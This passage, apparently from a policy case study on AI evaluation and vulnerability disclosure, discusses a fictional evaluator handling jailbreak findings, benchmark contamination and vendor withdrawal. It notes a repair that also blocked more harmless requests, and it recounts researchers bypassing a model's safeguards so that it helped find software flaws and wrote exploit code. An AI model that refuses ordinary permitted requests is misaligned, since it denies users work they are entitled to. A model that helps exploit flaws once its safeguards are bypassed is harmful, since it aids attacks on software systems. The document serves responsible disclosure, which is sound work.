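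Results can also single out one company for a weakness that its rivals share. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US restrictions of June 2026 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* notes that those models faced no comparable restrictions. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its comparison, but the government could have checked it before acting. Anthropic's repair blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests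 than before.

Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task they unlock, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Linnet's failure is narrow but easy to use. Northgate doesn't yet know how much the failure adds to existing tools, because the instructions might already be in public equipment manuals.

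Northgate should name Linnet if the instructions add a real danger, the prompt still fails on the other assistants, and customers can protect themselves. If the prompt also works on Kestrel's models, Northgate has to give Kestrel the details and a separate deadline. If Linnet is running final tests on a fix, one short, publicly announced extension is reasonable.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines partly as flaws with a feasible technical fix. Read literally, this excludes failures that nobody knows how to fix. Northgate's rule needs to cover those failures, because waiting for a fix could keep customers uninformed indefinitely. The same would apply to a failure in Merlin's open model, since Merlin couldn't fix the copies that customers had already downloaded.

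### Signs that the design is failing

**The gap between public and private scores grows.** This year Linnet's model did about equally well on the 100 published questions and the 300 private ones. Next year it gets 88 percent of the published questions right but 74 percent of the private ones. The 14-point gap is about 3.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Northgate should ask Linnet how it trained the model, base the reported result only on private questions and start replacing them. If all the models show a similar gap, the published answers have probably spread across the web, and Northgate has no reason to suspect Linnet in particular.

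**The press names the models.** Northgate should neither confirm nor deny the names, but should find out which clue the journalist used and remove it from future reports. If the regulator leaked the names, Northgate has to limit who receives them, because better wording won't help. If a newspaper wrongly blamed Plover for Linnet's failure, the regulator could privately reassure Plover's customers, and Northgate could decide sooner whether to name Linnet.

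If Plover withdraws, Northgate can keep it in the results by buying an ordinary account, as long as the terms of use allow testing. If Northgate can't do this, it should mention the withdrawal in next year's notice and compare only the models tested in both years. Northgate should also ask Plover why it left. If Plover objects to the handling of security failures, Northgate might offer more time for repairs, but it shouldn't give up its right to warn the regulator.
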